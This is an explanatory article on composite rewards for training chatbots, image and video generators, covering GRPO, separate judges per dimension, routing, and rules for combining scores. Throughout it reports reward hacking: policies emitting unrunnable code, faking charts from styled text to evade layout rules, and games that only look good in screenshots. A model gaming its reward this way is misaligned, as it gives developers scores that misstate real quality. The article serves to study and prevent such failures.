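# Composite rewards with a separate judge for each dimension

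## What it means to divide a reward among judges

Developers usually train chatbots and image generators in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a very large collection of text or pictures. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the high-scoring ones. The score is called the reward, the model being trained is the policy, and whatever produces the score is the judge. A judge may be a reward model (a neural network fitted to people's choices between outputs), a general-purpose language or vision model given written grading instructions, or a few lines of code that check a rule.

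A composite reward uses several judges, each scoring one quality, or dimension, of the output. Suppose an image generator is given the prompt "a nurse at work". One judge could score whether the picture is safe to show. Another could score its fidelity, meaning how well it matches the prompt (many image papers call this alignment). Two more could score aesthetics and fairness. The designer then has to turn the four scores into a signal that training can use.

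### How a score changes a model

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models solving mathematics problems. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The training program then computes an advantage for each output:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

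The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then generates a new group of outputs, and the cycle repeats.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to one problem. Three are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, so the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. Only differences within the group matter, so if all five answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. When scores nearly tie, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a negligible difference into a strong training signal.

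In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a family of image generators that turn random noise into a picture through a fixed series of steps. Reinforcement learning needs varied outputs, so they added randomness at each step but kept the same advantage formula. Their generator's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. Because the reward came from GenEval's scoring procedure, that rise alone would prove little, so they also tracked four image-quality and preference scores not used in training. These showed little or no decline.

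### Reward hacking

A judge's score stands in for something its designers care about, and reward hacking occurs when the score rises without that thing improving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can get a perfect score by closing its cameras while the floor stays dirty. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for cases where the real objective gets worse as the score rises.

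If a rare kind of output scores well by mistake, training can make it common even if the policy has no notion of cheating. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can be enough for training to keep the outputs with high scores.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators that cover pictures with huge lettering because a judge of rendered text scores it highly, even though it makes the pictures less realistic. Liu and colleagues found a subtler problem when they trained on a general preference score without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. Image quality held, but the pictures for a given prompt became more alike, which no score for a single picture could have detected.

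### Why use several scores

A single preference score hides trade-offs. PickScore, a reward model that Liu and colleagues used, gives one overall number that mixes fidelity with visual quality. A beautiful portrait of a nurse doing nothing in particular might score the same as a drab but accurate picture of a nurse changing a drip. Training would then favour neither, and nobody could tell from the score whether it reflected accuracy or beauty. This problem is central to Wang and colleagues' account of reward hacking. Human objectives have many parts, and a scalar reward compresses them into one number, so very different behaviours get the same score. The policy then drifts towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce.

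*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, however, that one number can represent the ordering that a particular task needs, so compression alone does not prove that hacking must follow. Using a panel of judges doesn't eliminate compression either, because standard GRPO needs a single reward per output and most composite systems eventually merge their scores. But with separate judges, the developer can inspect and change how the scores are merged, whereas in a single reward model, the way the dimensions are combined is hidden in the model's weights.

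Some dimensions can also be checked directly. For prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, Liu and colleagues counted the objects with a detector, divided the error in the count by the number requested, and subtracted the result from one. A picture with three nurses where the prompt asked for four scores 0.75. For lettering, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn the text in the picture into the text in the prompt. Mistakes by the detector or text reader can make these scores wrong, but the scores depend much less on taste than a general impression of quality does.

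Judges also differ in what they are good at. In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested image judges on pairs of pictures in which one was verifiably better. Small scoring models, mostly built on networks that match images with captions, beat open-source vision-language models on fidelity and image quality, but the vision-language models did better on safety and bias. This is decent evidence for giving different dimensions to different judges, although the best judge on average was GPT-4o, a large closed model of the time. A developer who can afford a strong general judge for everything has less need for specialists. Even so, the number of specialists has grown, and *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) lists reward models for photorealism and for the accuracy of rendered text alongside the general preference models.

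### What the extra judges cost

Developers must decide how much each judge's score counts. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, argues that developers often set these weights by intuition and that the settings do not carry over to new cases. In its example, a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well on safe prompts but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones.

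More judges also require more computing. GRPO was appealing partly because it removed an auxiliary network about as large as the policy itself, and a panel of large judges can easily bring back that computational load. Judges that compare outputs two at a time require especially heavy computing, since a group of just eight pictures contains 28 pairs. *PosterReward* (2026) raises this problem for image training.

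Each added judge can also be wrong in its own way. Xu and colleagues observe that this defeats one simple remedy for reward hacking, stopping training early, because the right time to stop differs between reward models. Even a judge with a narrow job can reward the wrong thing. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them habitually.

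A policy trained on several rewards may score lower on a given reward than a policy trained on that reward alone, though the loss can be small. *PromptRL* (2026) compared one image generator trained on three rewards with three generators trained on one reward each. Without any tuning of the reward weights, the shared generator scored 0.93 against 0.97 on GenEval, 0.96 against 0.98 on rendered text and 23.94 against 24.05 on PickScore.

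### Four judges and one nurse

The four dimensions of the running example correspond closely to the four that Chen and colleagues used.

The fidelity judge checks whether the picture matches the prompt, which here means whether it shows a nurse and whether the nurse is working. Chen and colleagues divide this dimension into objects, attributes, actions, spatial relations and counts, and "at work" falls under actions. A picture of a nurse asleep in a chair should lose marks on this dimension, however well it is drawn.

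Safety concerns what the picture shows, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A hospital scene could contain shocking injuries or a sexualized nurse. Some unsafe content is easy to miss, and Chen and colleagues include images where only a small part of the frame is unsuitable.

Aesthetics is the most subjective of the four dimensions, so Chen and colleagues rely on flaws that people can verify, such as distorted faces, malformed limbs and blur. An aesthetics judge used in training might also reward light, colour and composition, where its own preferences would affect the score more.

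Fairness is different because it has to be scored over a set of pictures. Chen and colleagues mention that image models tend to depict nurses as white women. One picture of a white woman in scrubs is a perfectly good response to a prompt for a nurse, so a judge that scores one picture at a time cannot measure this bias. It appears only across many pictures, for example when a hundred of them all show white women.

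This is different from the fairness of the judge. Chen and colleagues showed judges pictures of people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation, and counted a judge as unbiased if its scores stayed the same. That is a sensible requirement. But a judge that scores nurses the same regardless of age, race or gender does not reward the policy for changing the mix of nurses it draws, so a policy that drew only white women could keep doing so.

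*Z-Reward* (2026) scores images on fidelity, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, with no separate score for safety or fairness. Developers can choose other dimensions. A quality without its own judge can still improve or decline during training, but the reward will not measure that change directly.

### Three meanings of routing

Writers on composite rewards use "routing" for three arrangements that have rather different consequences.

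In the simplest arrangement, every judge scores every output on its own dimension. In *Z-Reward*, for example, each image receives all four scores, and a fixed procedure for the task combines them. The developer decides which judge scores which dimension before training starts, and there is no other routing.

Other systems sort the prompts and send each kind to different judges. Xu and colleagues separate prompts by task and give each task its own reward model, additional judges and training settings. For example, mathematics answers must be correct, and replies to harmless chat questions must not be refusals. *TLive-Omni* (2026), a model for understanding live shopping broadcasts, similarly selects from a pool of reward functions. Each function lists the tasks it applies to, and the training program drops the functions that don't apply and rescales the remaining weights. If the weights were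 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the last function would change the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. In *RLAR* (2026), a language model picks a suitable reward model for each query.

The remaining arrangement is a gate, a small network that sets the weights for each case. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for video in *MJ-VIDEO*. They started from the idea that what matters depends on the clip, with coherence counting for more in a sports video and safety in a cartoon. The gate takes the instruction and the video as input and gives five aspects non-negative weights that sum to one. A second gate does the same for the finer criteria within each aspect, 28 in all.

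Whether the weights depend only on the prompt or also on the output matters for training because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. If the router sorts by prompt, the same judges score all the nurse pictures in a group with the same weights, so the scores remain comparable. A gate that also uses the output can weight two nurse pictures differently. A policy could then, in principle, raise its reward without improving on any dimension, by producing pictures that shift the weight towards a dimension on which it already does well.

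### Specialist panels and ensembles

The four judges of the nurse picture form a specialist panel, in which each judge scores a different dimension. An ensemble is a set of judges that all score the same thing, such as three reward models that each rate fidelity. Published work often discusses panels and ensembles together, but they serve different purposes.

Developers build ensembles to reduce error. If three fidelity judges make different mistakes, their average should be more reliable than any one of them. A related technique averages the internal parameters of several reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* credits it to Ramé and colleagues, whose tests showed less reward hacking. This technique produces a single judge, so there is no disagreement to examine. But when *RLAR* tried averaging with reward models from a public leaderboard,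 accuracy fell markedly as the pool grew to 50. Adding weaker judges can reduce accuracy more than averaging improves it.

Suppose three fidelity judges, calibrated to the same scale, give a picture of a nurse 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. They measure the same thing, so at least one is wrong, and the disagreement is a reason to check again. Now suppose a fidelity judge gives a picture 0.9 and a safety judge gives it 0.2. Both scores may be right, since the picture may realistically show a nurse treating a gruesome wound. Averaging them would set how much fidelity makes up for a given amount of gore, rather than cancel an error, and the developer has to defend that value judgment on other grounds.

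Agreement among judges needs the same care. If all three fidelity judges learned from old photographs in which nurses wear white caps, all three may overrate a picture of a cap and underrate a nurse in modern scrubs. Their scores will agree closely, so the spread of the ensemble's scores won't reveal this shared error.

The distinction between a panel and an ensemble is less clear in real systems. A panel can contain a small ensemble for each dimension, which makes it possible to measure disagreement about fidelity separately from conflict between fidelity and safety. General preference models are harder to classify. PickScore and ImageReward both rate overall appeal, so they look like an ensemble, but they may differ in how much weight they give to fidelity and beauty. When they disagree about the picture of the nurse, one may be mistaken, or the difference may come from those weights.

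A developer with several judges therefore has to decide how to combine their scores. They could add the scores up with weights, treat some dimensions as requirements that an output must meet, or use a gate. The developer also has to work out whether a disagreement between the judges indicates an error or gives the policy something to exploit.

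## How published systems assign dimensions to judges

Most of what outsiders know about composite rewards in real systems comes from the developers' own technical reports. These reports are good evidence of what a team built but weaker evidence that dividing the reward improved the model, because teams usually change the data, the training method and the judges together, then compare the finished model with the one they started from. A few reports include a comparison in which only the reward differs, and these deserve more weight.

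### Early designs for chatbots

*Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with two reward models. One learned from people's choices between answers. The other estimated whether an answer broke any of 23 written rules, such as a rule against threats. Training used both scores together. People who deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The team also found biases that appeared only across many answers, so a rule about single answers would miss them.

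Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) also had two reward models, one for helpfulness (H) and one for safety (S), but switched between them:

reward = S, if the prompt is flagged as safety-related or S < 0.15

reward = H, otherwise

Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe and the answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness. The reward is 0.9 whether its safety score is 0.6 or 0.99, but if its safety score is 0.10, the reward is 0.10. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, so the flag on the prompt mattered a good deal. Before training, the team also rescaled the combined scores to balance them against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

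In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI divided the safety judgment into short statements about each answer, for example that it contains an apology or sounds judgmental, and had a language model check each one. They used a small formula with fitted weights to turn the results into a safety score, then added this to the score from a helpfulness reward model. Which statements counted in an answer's favour depended on whether the prompt called for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or a helpful answer. On a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

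### Sorting the prompts first

*Llama 2* distinguished safety prompts from all others. Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a later Meta system from Xu and colleagues, has five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement (writing answers that users will like) and harmful requests. In each task, the reward model gives a graded score, while the additional judges only pass or fail an answer.

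Three reward models cover the five tasks. The first scores helpfulness in chat, instruction following, and mathematics and coding. The team saw that these three tasks were positively correlated and expected one model trained on all the data for them to beat three separate models. The second predicts whether users will like an answer, and the third, a smaller model, scores answers to harmful requests.

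The team chose the pass/fail judges to cover known weaknesses of the reward models. A reward model may give a high score to a wrong solution that reads well. A script therefore compares the final answer to each mathematics problem with the correct one, and code must pass unit tests that run it and check its output. Another script checks more than 30 kinds of exact instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Language models check what a script cannot, such as whether an answer refuses a harmless question, contradicts verified facts or contains unsafe material. Even within general chat, the factuality judge applies only to prompts from two sets of factual questions.

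For each task, training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
2. Each judge for that task passes or fails every answer.
3. The reward model scores the answer and a baseline answer to the same prompt. A logistic function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the new answer is better.
4. If any judge has failed the answer, its reward becomes zero.
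5. The reward shrinks as the policy's probability of giving that answer rises above the original model's, and reaches zero at a limit that the developer sets for the task.
6. The training program subtracts the average reward and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters.

Leaving out the fifth step, the reward is:

reward = σ(score of answer − score of baseline), if every judge passes the answer

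reward = 0, if any judge fails it

Here σ is the logistic function. For example, the reward model might score three answers to a mathematics problem at 1, 0 and 2 points above the baseline. The first two answers receive rewards of 0.73 and 0.50. The third is wrong, so it receives 0. Without the judge, it would have received 0.88, the highest reward of the three. If these were the only answers in the batch, subtracting their average reward of 0.41 would leave +0.32, +0.09 and −0.41.

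Finally, CGPO multiplies each task's gradient by a preset weight and adds the five together. The developer no longer has to decide how much helpfulness makes up for harm within one answer, but still has to decide how much progress in mathematics counts against progress on harmful requests. Xu and colleagues leave automatic ways of setting the task weights to future work. The developer also sets the drift limit and the number of answers per prompt for each task. Mathematics, coding and instruction following get more answers and a looser limit than chat, because their judges are precise and finding a correct answer can take many attempts.

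CGPO has two other versions. One discards the answers that fail, then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answer that remains. The other pairs the highest-scoring passing answer with the lowest-scoring failing one and trains the policy to prefer the passing one.

### How CGPO compared with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B with all three versions and with two standard methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older form of reinforcement learning. Here it used a single reward model, trained on the combined data of the other three reward models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. All the runs started from a model that already had some DPO training. The table shows selected results, in percent.

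| Test | DPO | PPO | CGPO, gradient | CGPO, best answer | CGPO, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval (coding), no worked examples | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval (coding), four worked examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
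| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The PPO model's score on HumanEval without examples was almost zero, and on MBPP, a set of beginners' programming tasks, it fell to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. But with four worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 66% on HumanEval and 62% on MBPP, so it had not forgotten how to program. More likely, it had started to present its code in a form the test could not run, and the reward model did not penalize this.

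The first two versions of CGPO beat PPO on most tests, though the paper concludes that they beat it on all of them. The gradient version gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, more than either standard method, but refused far fewer harmless requests. The version that learns from pairs gave the fewest unsafe answers but refused the most harmless requests. On engagement, the gradient version and PPO tied at 0.81. The engagement test is weak evidence in any case, because its scores came from the same predictor that labelled the training data for the engagement reward model.

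PPO and CGPO differed in several ways at once: the number of reward models, the pass/fail judges, the treatment of scores and the settings for each task. A second experiment is more informative because Xu and colleagues changed only one of these, removing all the pass/fail judges from the gradient version of CGPO. After about 180 training steps, its coding scores without examples began to fall much as PPO's had, and its gains in mathematics were smaller. The judges, rather than the separate reward models for separate tasks, had prevented the collapse. Since the coding judge runs the code, the result supports checking answers against something real more than it supports dividing a reward among judges.

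### A judge that sets its own weights

CGPO sorts by prompt alone. MJ-VIDEO, the video judge that Tong and colleagues built, also looks at the clip before its two gates set the weights. All its scores come from one network of two billion parameters, small by current standards. Its five aspects are fidelity, safety, visual detail, coherence over time, and fairness, and each aspect has between five and seven criteria. The overall score is:

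overall score = Σᵢ aᵢ (Σⱼ bᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the clip's score on criterion j of aspect i, bᵢⱼ is the weight of that criterion within its aspect, and aᵢ is the weight of the aspect. If one gate gives safety a weight of 0.4 and the other gives "shocking content" a weight of 0.25 within safety, a tenth of the shocking-content score goes into the total.

The fairness criteria measure whether the gender, age, job, race and education of the people shown match what a viewer would expect from the caption. This is similar to measuring fidelity, and it misses bias that appears only across many clips.

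Tong and colleagues trained the network on 4,336 pairs of clips and kept 1,085 for testing. Human annotators had scored each clip on all 28 criteria and chosen the better clip of each pair for each aspect and overall. The network learned the criterion scores first, then the preferences for each aspect, and then the overall preferences. In the overall test, it agreed with people on 68.75% of pairs, against 58.47% for VideoScore, the best earlier judge. On pairs from SafeSora, a dataset that had supplied some of MJ-VIDEO's own pairs, the figures were 64.16% and 55.33%. On GenAI-Bench, which had supplied none, they were closer, at 70.28% and 69.14%.

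The results for single aspects are based on much less data than the size of the test set suggests. MJ-VIDEO's accuracy was 83.33% on safety and 69.23% on fairness. The smallest samples that give those percentages are five correct out of six pairs and nine out of 13. Multiples such as ten out of 12 would fit too, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they had little test data for fairness. If the safety figure comes from six pairs and the fairness figure from 13, the 95% confidence intervals are about 44% to 97% for safety and 42% to 87% for fairness, and neither result would rule out guessing. Even the overall comparison may use fewer pairs than the full test set of 1,085. VideoScore's 58.47% is not a possible result on 1,085 pairs, but 69 out of 118 gives that percentage, and the scores of several other judges also fit 118 pairs.

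High accuracy can also mislead when nearly all the clips are good. MJ-VIDEO reached 98% accuracy in judging whether objects keep their places from one moment to the next, but its F1 score, which also reflects how well a judge finds the rare bad cases, was only 49%. A judge that called almost every clip good would get about the same scores.

Tong and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the gates with a single layer producing one overall score. The full judge was on average 5.45% better across the three test sets. This is direct evidence that a divided judge can agree with people more often than an undivided one, though the gain is modest. The gates may not explain the whole gain, since the single-score version also lacked separate outputs for learning from the detailed labels.

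### Rules for what a program can check

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that turn a short brief into a lesson slide or an interactive web page. Its reward uses rules to score whatever a program can determine and vision-language models to score what requires judgment. The visual judges see the finished slide or page as an image, so a policy cannot raise its score by describing its own work favourably.

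For slides, the reward is 0.6 times a vision judge's content score plus 0.4 times a rule-based layout score, both out of five. The rules measure problems such as overlapping elements, tables that run off the slide and wasted space.

Pages have a longer list of scores, each of which the team converts to a measure of defects:

- Visual quality, which a vision judge scores, has a weight of 0.4.
- Content, also from a vision judge, has a weight of 0.3.
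- Interactivity, which a program measures by operating the page's controls in a real browser, has a weight of 0.3.
- The page's appearance on a tablet and on a phone has a weight of 0.1 each.

The weights add up to 1.2, and the reward is one minus the weighted average of the defects, so visual quality accounts for a third of the reward, and content and interactivity for a quarter each.

Stated weights can also mislead if one of the scores is faulty. In early slide training, a bug in how the rules handled coordinates weakened the layout score, which had 40% of the stated weight. In the worst case, content scores rose by 0.46 while layout scores fell by 0.31, and the share of slides with badly broken layouts reached 45%. After the team fixed the bug, a model improved on both dimensions. The rules needed other repairs, including a penalty for fake charts, which the policy had begun to build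 from styled text to avoid the rules for real ones.

The interactivity measurement was added later, in the clearest experiment in any of these reports. At first, all the web page judges looked at still images. When the team made educational games a third of the training examples, the policy's game scores fell by 12.1 points because its games looked good in a screenshot but did not work. The team then added the browser test and a rule that catches complete failures, and retrained from the same starting model with the same data and schedule. Game scores rose by 5.8 points. Under the new scoring, a larger model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 for games, while its counterpart trained on the new reward scored 57.6.

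Only the reward changed between the paired runs, so the reward almost certainly caused the difference. The team introduced the browser test and the failure rule together, so their separate effects are unknown. The evaluation also used the same scoring as the new reward, which favours the model trained on it. But testers checking pages by hand also found a smaller share unusable after the change (10% of 30 pages, down from 25% of 24). As with CGPO's unit tests, the improvement came from measuring something that no judge had measured before. A single judge with access to the browser test might have done just as well.

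Slides and pages need different rewards, so when the team trained one small model on both at once, a router sent each output to the right set of judges. If the router could not recognize an output's type, it stopped with an error, because a score of zero would have trained the policy against good outputs. The two rewards did not need a common scale, because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. The mixed run scored 74.1 on slides and 59.0 on pages. The team released a different model, trained first on slides and then on pages, which scored 75.1 and 61.7.

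*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, applies a similar division to AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Each task has a label that a router uses to choose how to score the agent's work. The router sends some results to rules that compare them with a reference answer, some to a language model with a rubric (a written list of requirements), and some to both. If a rule crashes, a language model scores the result instead. This keeps training running where CogEvol's router would stop, but a more subjective judge sometimes scores a dimension that was meant to have a strict one.

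The Huawei team also chose its language-model judges with training in mind. A judge can be right about most requirements and still rank two attempts at the same task in the wrong order, and training then reinforces the worse one. So the team checked how often each candidate judge flipped the sign of an attempt's advantage, whether it ranked attempts in the right order, and whether it gave the same attempt the same score twice. Judges had to meet a minimum standard on each measure, so a strong result on one could not make up for a failure on another.

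The finished agent completed 37.11% of a set of difficult tasks, up from 9.16% for the model it started from. That gain reflects the combined effect of new training data, imitation of successful attempts and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much the router contributed.

### Image and video generators

Programs can check fewer properties of generated images, so developers of image generators assign most dimensions to learned judges. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese retailer JD that was trained with separate reward models for aesthetics and fidelity, among others. For image editing, the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, to score whether an edit follows the instruction and whether it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The team considered such models poor judges of whether a picture looks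 natural to people, so it used HPSv3, a reward model of human preferences, to score naturalness. Gemini first writes a caption for the picture that the edit should produce, and HPSv3 then scores the edited picture against that caption.

Following the instruction conflicts with preserving the picture. If the user asks for a nurse's blue scrubs to become green, a policy can preserve the picture perfectly by returning it unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore replaced the simple weighted sum of these two scores with a reward that stays low if the edit does not follow the instruction, however well it preserves everything else. For the final combination, they computed a separate advantage for each reward and took a weighted sum of the advantages.

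After reinforcement learning, the editor's overall score on GEdit, a benchmark of editing instructions, rose from 8.090 to 8.276 in English and from 7.753 to 8.125 in Chinese. In English, nearly all of the gain came from better instruction following, and visual quality rose by only 0.006. This before-and-after comparison suggests that training on these rewards helped, but a single judge might have produced the same gain.

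Video adds movement as a dimension to score. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) used three reward models. A foundational model covered fidelity and the stability of shapes, another scored motion, and a third scored aesthetics from individual frames. The models were divided by the input they required as well as by the dimensions they scored. A single frame can show whether a nurse is well lit, but judging whether she walks naturally requires a sequence of frames.

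### One model that answers several questions

Another ByteDance team, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), took the opposite approach in *OneReward* and trained a single vision-language model to judge every dimension of several editing tasks. The judge receives two pictures and a question that names the task and the dimension, such as aesthetics, and answers whether the first picture is better. During training, one picture comes from the policy and the other from a reference model, and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". The training program queries the judge on each relevant dimension in turn and averages the results.

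Naming the task matters because the same picture can be a success in one task and a failure in another. The judge should reward a well-drawn nurse if the user asked the model to fill an empty chair with one, but the same nurse is a mistake if the user wanted someone removed from the chair.

Gong and colleagues argue that a separate reward model for every dimension of every task would be expensive to train and hard to tune. They also say that a judge scoring one edited picture at a time focuses too much on the unchanged background. The first argument is a valid reason to use a single model, but the second is a reason to compare pictures in pairs, which separate judges could also do.

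The combined judge was better at some dimensions than others. When the task was to fill in part of a picture, it agreed with human choices on 83.77% of pairs for fidelity, 74.63% for structure, 74.23% for consistency with the surroundings and 72.10% for aesthetics. For object removal, where it judged only the quality of the removal, it agreed on 84.93%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the test left out the closest decisions. Annotators had picked the best and worst of several pictures, and the team had thrown out cases where the differences were negligible.

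In a study with 40 participants, people found 69.04% of the trained generator's filled-in pictures usable, against 52.11% for the best competitor. But the competitors were different products built on different models. People also preferred the trained generator to its own starting model, which is better evidence that the reward worked. The team did not report training the same generator with separate judges, so the results don't show whether one judge is as good as several.

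A single network can also act as several judges. Sparrow's rule model was one network that received one rule at a time, much as OneReward receives one dimension at a time. MJ-VIDEO produces 28 scores from one network. Both arrangements keep the scores separate, but all the scores depend on the same network. If it mistakes a nurse in a picture for a patient, for example, the error can affect every score. Separate networks offer some protection against this, though less if they were trained on similar data.

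### Safety, fidelity, aesthetics and fairness together

None of these systems trained a model against four separate judges for safety, fidelity, aesthetics and fairness. CGPO has judges for safety and following instructions but none for fairness. CogEvol, JoyAI-Image and OneReward score fidelity and some form of visual quality, but none lists safety or fairness as a separate part of the reward. A developer may still handle safety elsewhere, for example by filtering training data or blocking certain prompts.

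In the nearest case, Tong and colleagues used MJ-VIDEO's overall score to train VideoCrafter2, an existing video generator, on 5,000 prompts. That score includes all four dimensions, although they come from one network and the gates set how much each one counts for a given clip. In human evaluation, the generator's video quality score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 and its fidelity score from 68.8 to 79.2. Training the same generator on VideoScore's ratings gave 64.5 and 74.8. Tong and colleagues did not report whether the trained generator's videos were safer or fairer.

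## The mathematics of combining scores

CogEvol adds its scores, CGPO cancels the reward of an answer that fails a check, and MJ-VIDEO changes its weights from clip to clip. The choice of rule affects which outputs training favours, and each rule makes sense only if the judges' scores have certain properties.

In the table below, sᵢ is judge i's score for an output, wᵢ is the weight on that score and t is a threshold. The last column lists changes to the judges' scales that don't affect which output (or, for the constraint, which policy) is best. The fewer of these changes a rule allows, the more closely the scales have to match.

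| Rule | Reward | Changes of scale that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ | Adding a constant to any one score |
| Minimum | minᵢ sᵢ | Putting every score through the same increasing function |
| Product | Πᵢ sᵢ^(wᵢ) | Multiplying any one score by a positive constant |
| Hard veto | s₁ if s₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Any change to s₂ that preserves its order, if t moves with it |
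| Constraint with a multiplier | s₁ + λ(s₂ − t), where λ changes during training | Shifting or stretching s₂, if t moves with it |
| Gated weights | Σᵢ wᵢ(x, y)sᵢ, where the weights sum to one and depend on the prompt x and the output y | Adding the same constant to every score |

### What each rule lets a policy trade

In a weighted sum, a gain on one dimension can offset any loss on another, at a constant rate. If fidelity has a weight of 0.6 and aesthetics 0.4, a gain of 0.3 on aesthetics makes up for a loss of 0.2 on fidelity, whether the picture matches the prompt almost perfectly or hardly at all. Using a weighted sum therefore means assuming that a step of 0.1 is worth the same everywhere on a judge's scale.

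Under the minimum rule, a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another, because only the lowest score counts. The rule depends on 0.5 meaning the same thing from every judge. If a safety judge rarely goes above 0.6 while the other judges usually give 0.8, safety will nearly always be the lowest score, and the policy will train on little else. A more flexible version, the Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, gives each dimension an ideal score and a weight, and penalizes the largest weighted shortfall. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a form that also subtracts a tiny multiple of all the shortfalls. This breaks ties such as (0.5, 0.5) versus (0.5, 0.9), which the plain minimum scores the same.

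When scores are multiplied, doubling one makes up for halving another. Raising aesthetics from 0.2 to 0.4 offsets a drop in fidelity from 0.8 to 0.4, but almost nothing makes up for a score near zero. The scores must be positive, and zero must mean complete failure. Many designers add the logarithms of the scores instead, which ranks individual outputs the same way but changes the training signal. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so one very bad output can account for most of a group's standard deviation and shrink the differences among the rest.

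With a hard veto, as in CGPO, no other score can make up for a failure, and exceeding the threshold earns nothing extra. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) rewards a program for speed only if it passes every test. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) trains models to write image captions and sets a caption's language score to zero if it is much shorter or longer than a reference caption. This works only if zero is the lowest possible score. If scores ran from −3 to 3, a caption that failed the length check would score higher than one that passed with a −1. A veto also gives no signal about how to improve when every output in a group fails, so *CorrGRPO* adds small rewards for intermediate steps such as valid syntax and running without errors.

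A gate like MJ-VIDEO's varies the weights from case to case, so a policy can raise its reward by changing the weights instead of the scores. Suppose two pictures both score 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for aesthetics. The gate treats one as a photograph and gives safety a weight of 0.2 and aesthetics 0.8, for a total of 0.58. It treats the other as a cartoon and reverses the weights, for a total of 0.82. The policy can therefore gain 0.24 by switching from photographs to cartoons.

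### Why the stated weights mislead

GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so a judge that gives every output the same score has no influence, whatever its weight. More generally, a judge's influence depends on its effective weight:

effective weight = stated weight × spread of the judge's scores within the group

Suppose safety and aesthetics each have a weight of 0.5, but the standard deviation of scores is 0.05 for safety and 0.5 for aesthetics. Scoring one standard deviation above average raises a picture's total by 0.025 on safety and by 0.25 on aesthetics. Aesthetics therefore counts ten times as much, and the developer would have to give safety ten times the weight of aesthetics to make them count equally.

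Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this for very large groups. If σᵢ is the spread of judge i's scores after weighting and σ is the spread of the total, then:

correlation of score i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + sum of score i's covariances with the other scores) / (σ × σᵢ)

If the scores are unrelated, the covariances are zero and this reduces to σᵢ/σ. In the example, that gives about 0.1 for safety and 0.995 for aesthetics. If safety and aesthetics instead have a correlation of −0.3, safety's correlation with the advantage falls to about −0.2, so training would on average favour the less safe pictures even though half the stated weight is on safety. In this example, any correlation between the two scores below −0.1 reverses the sign.

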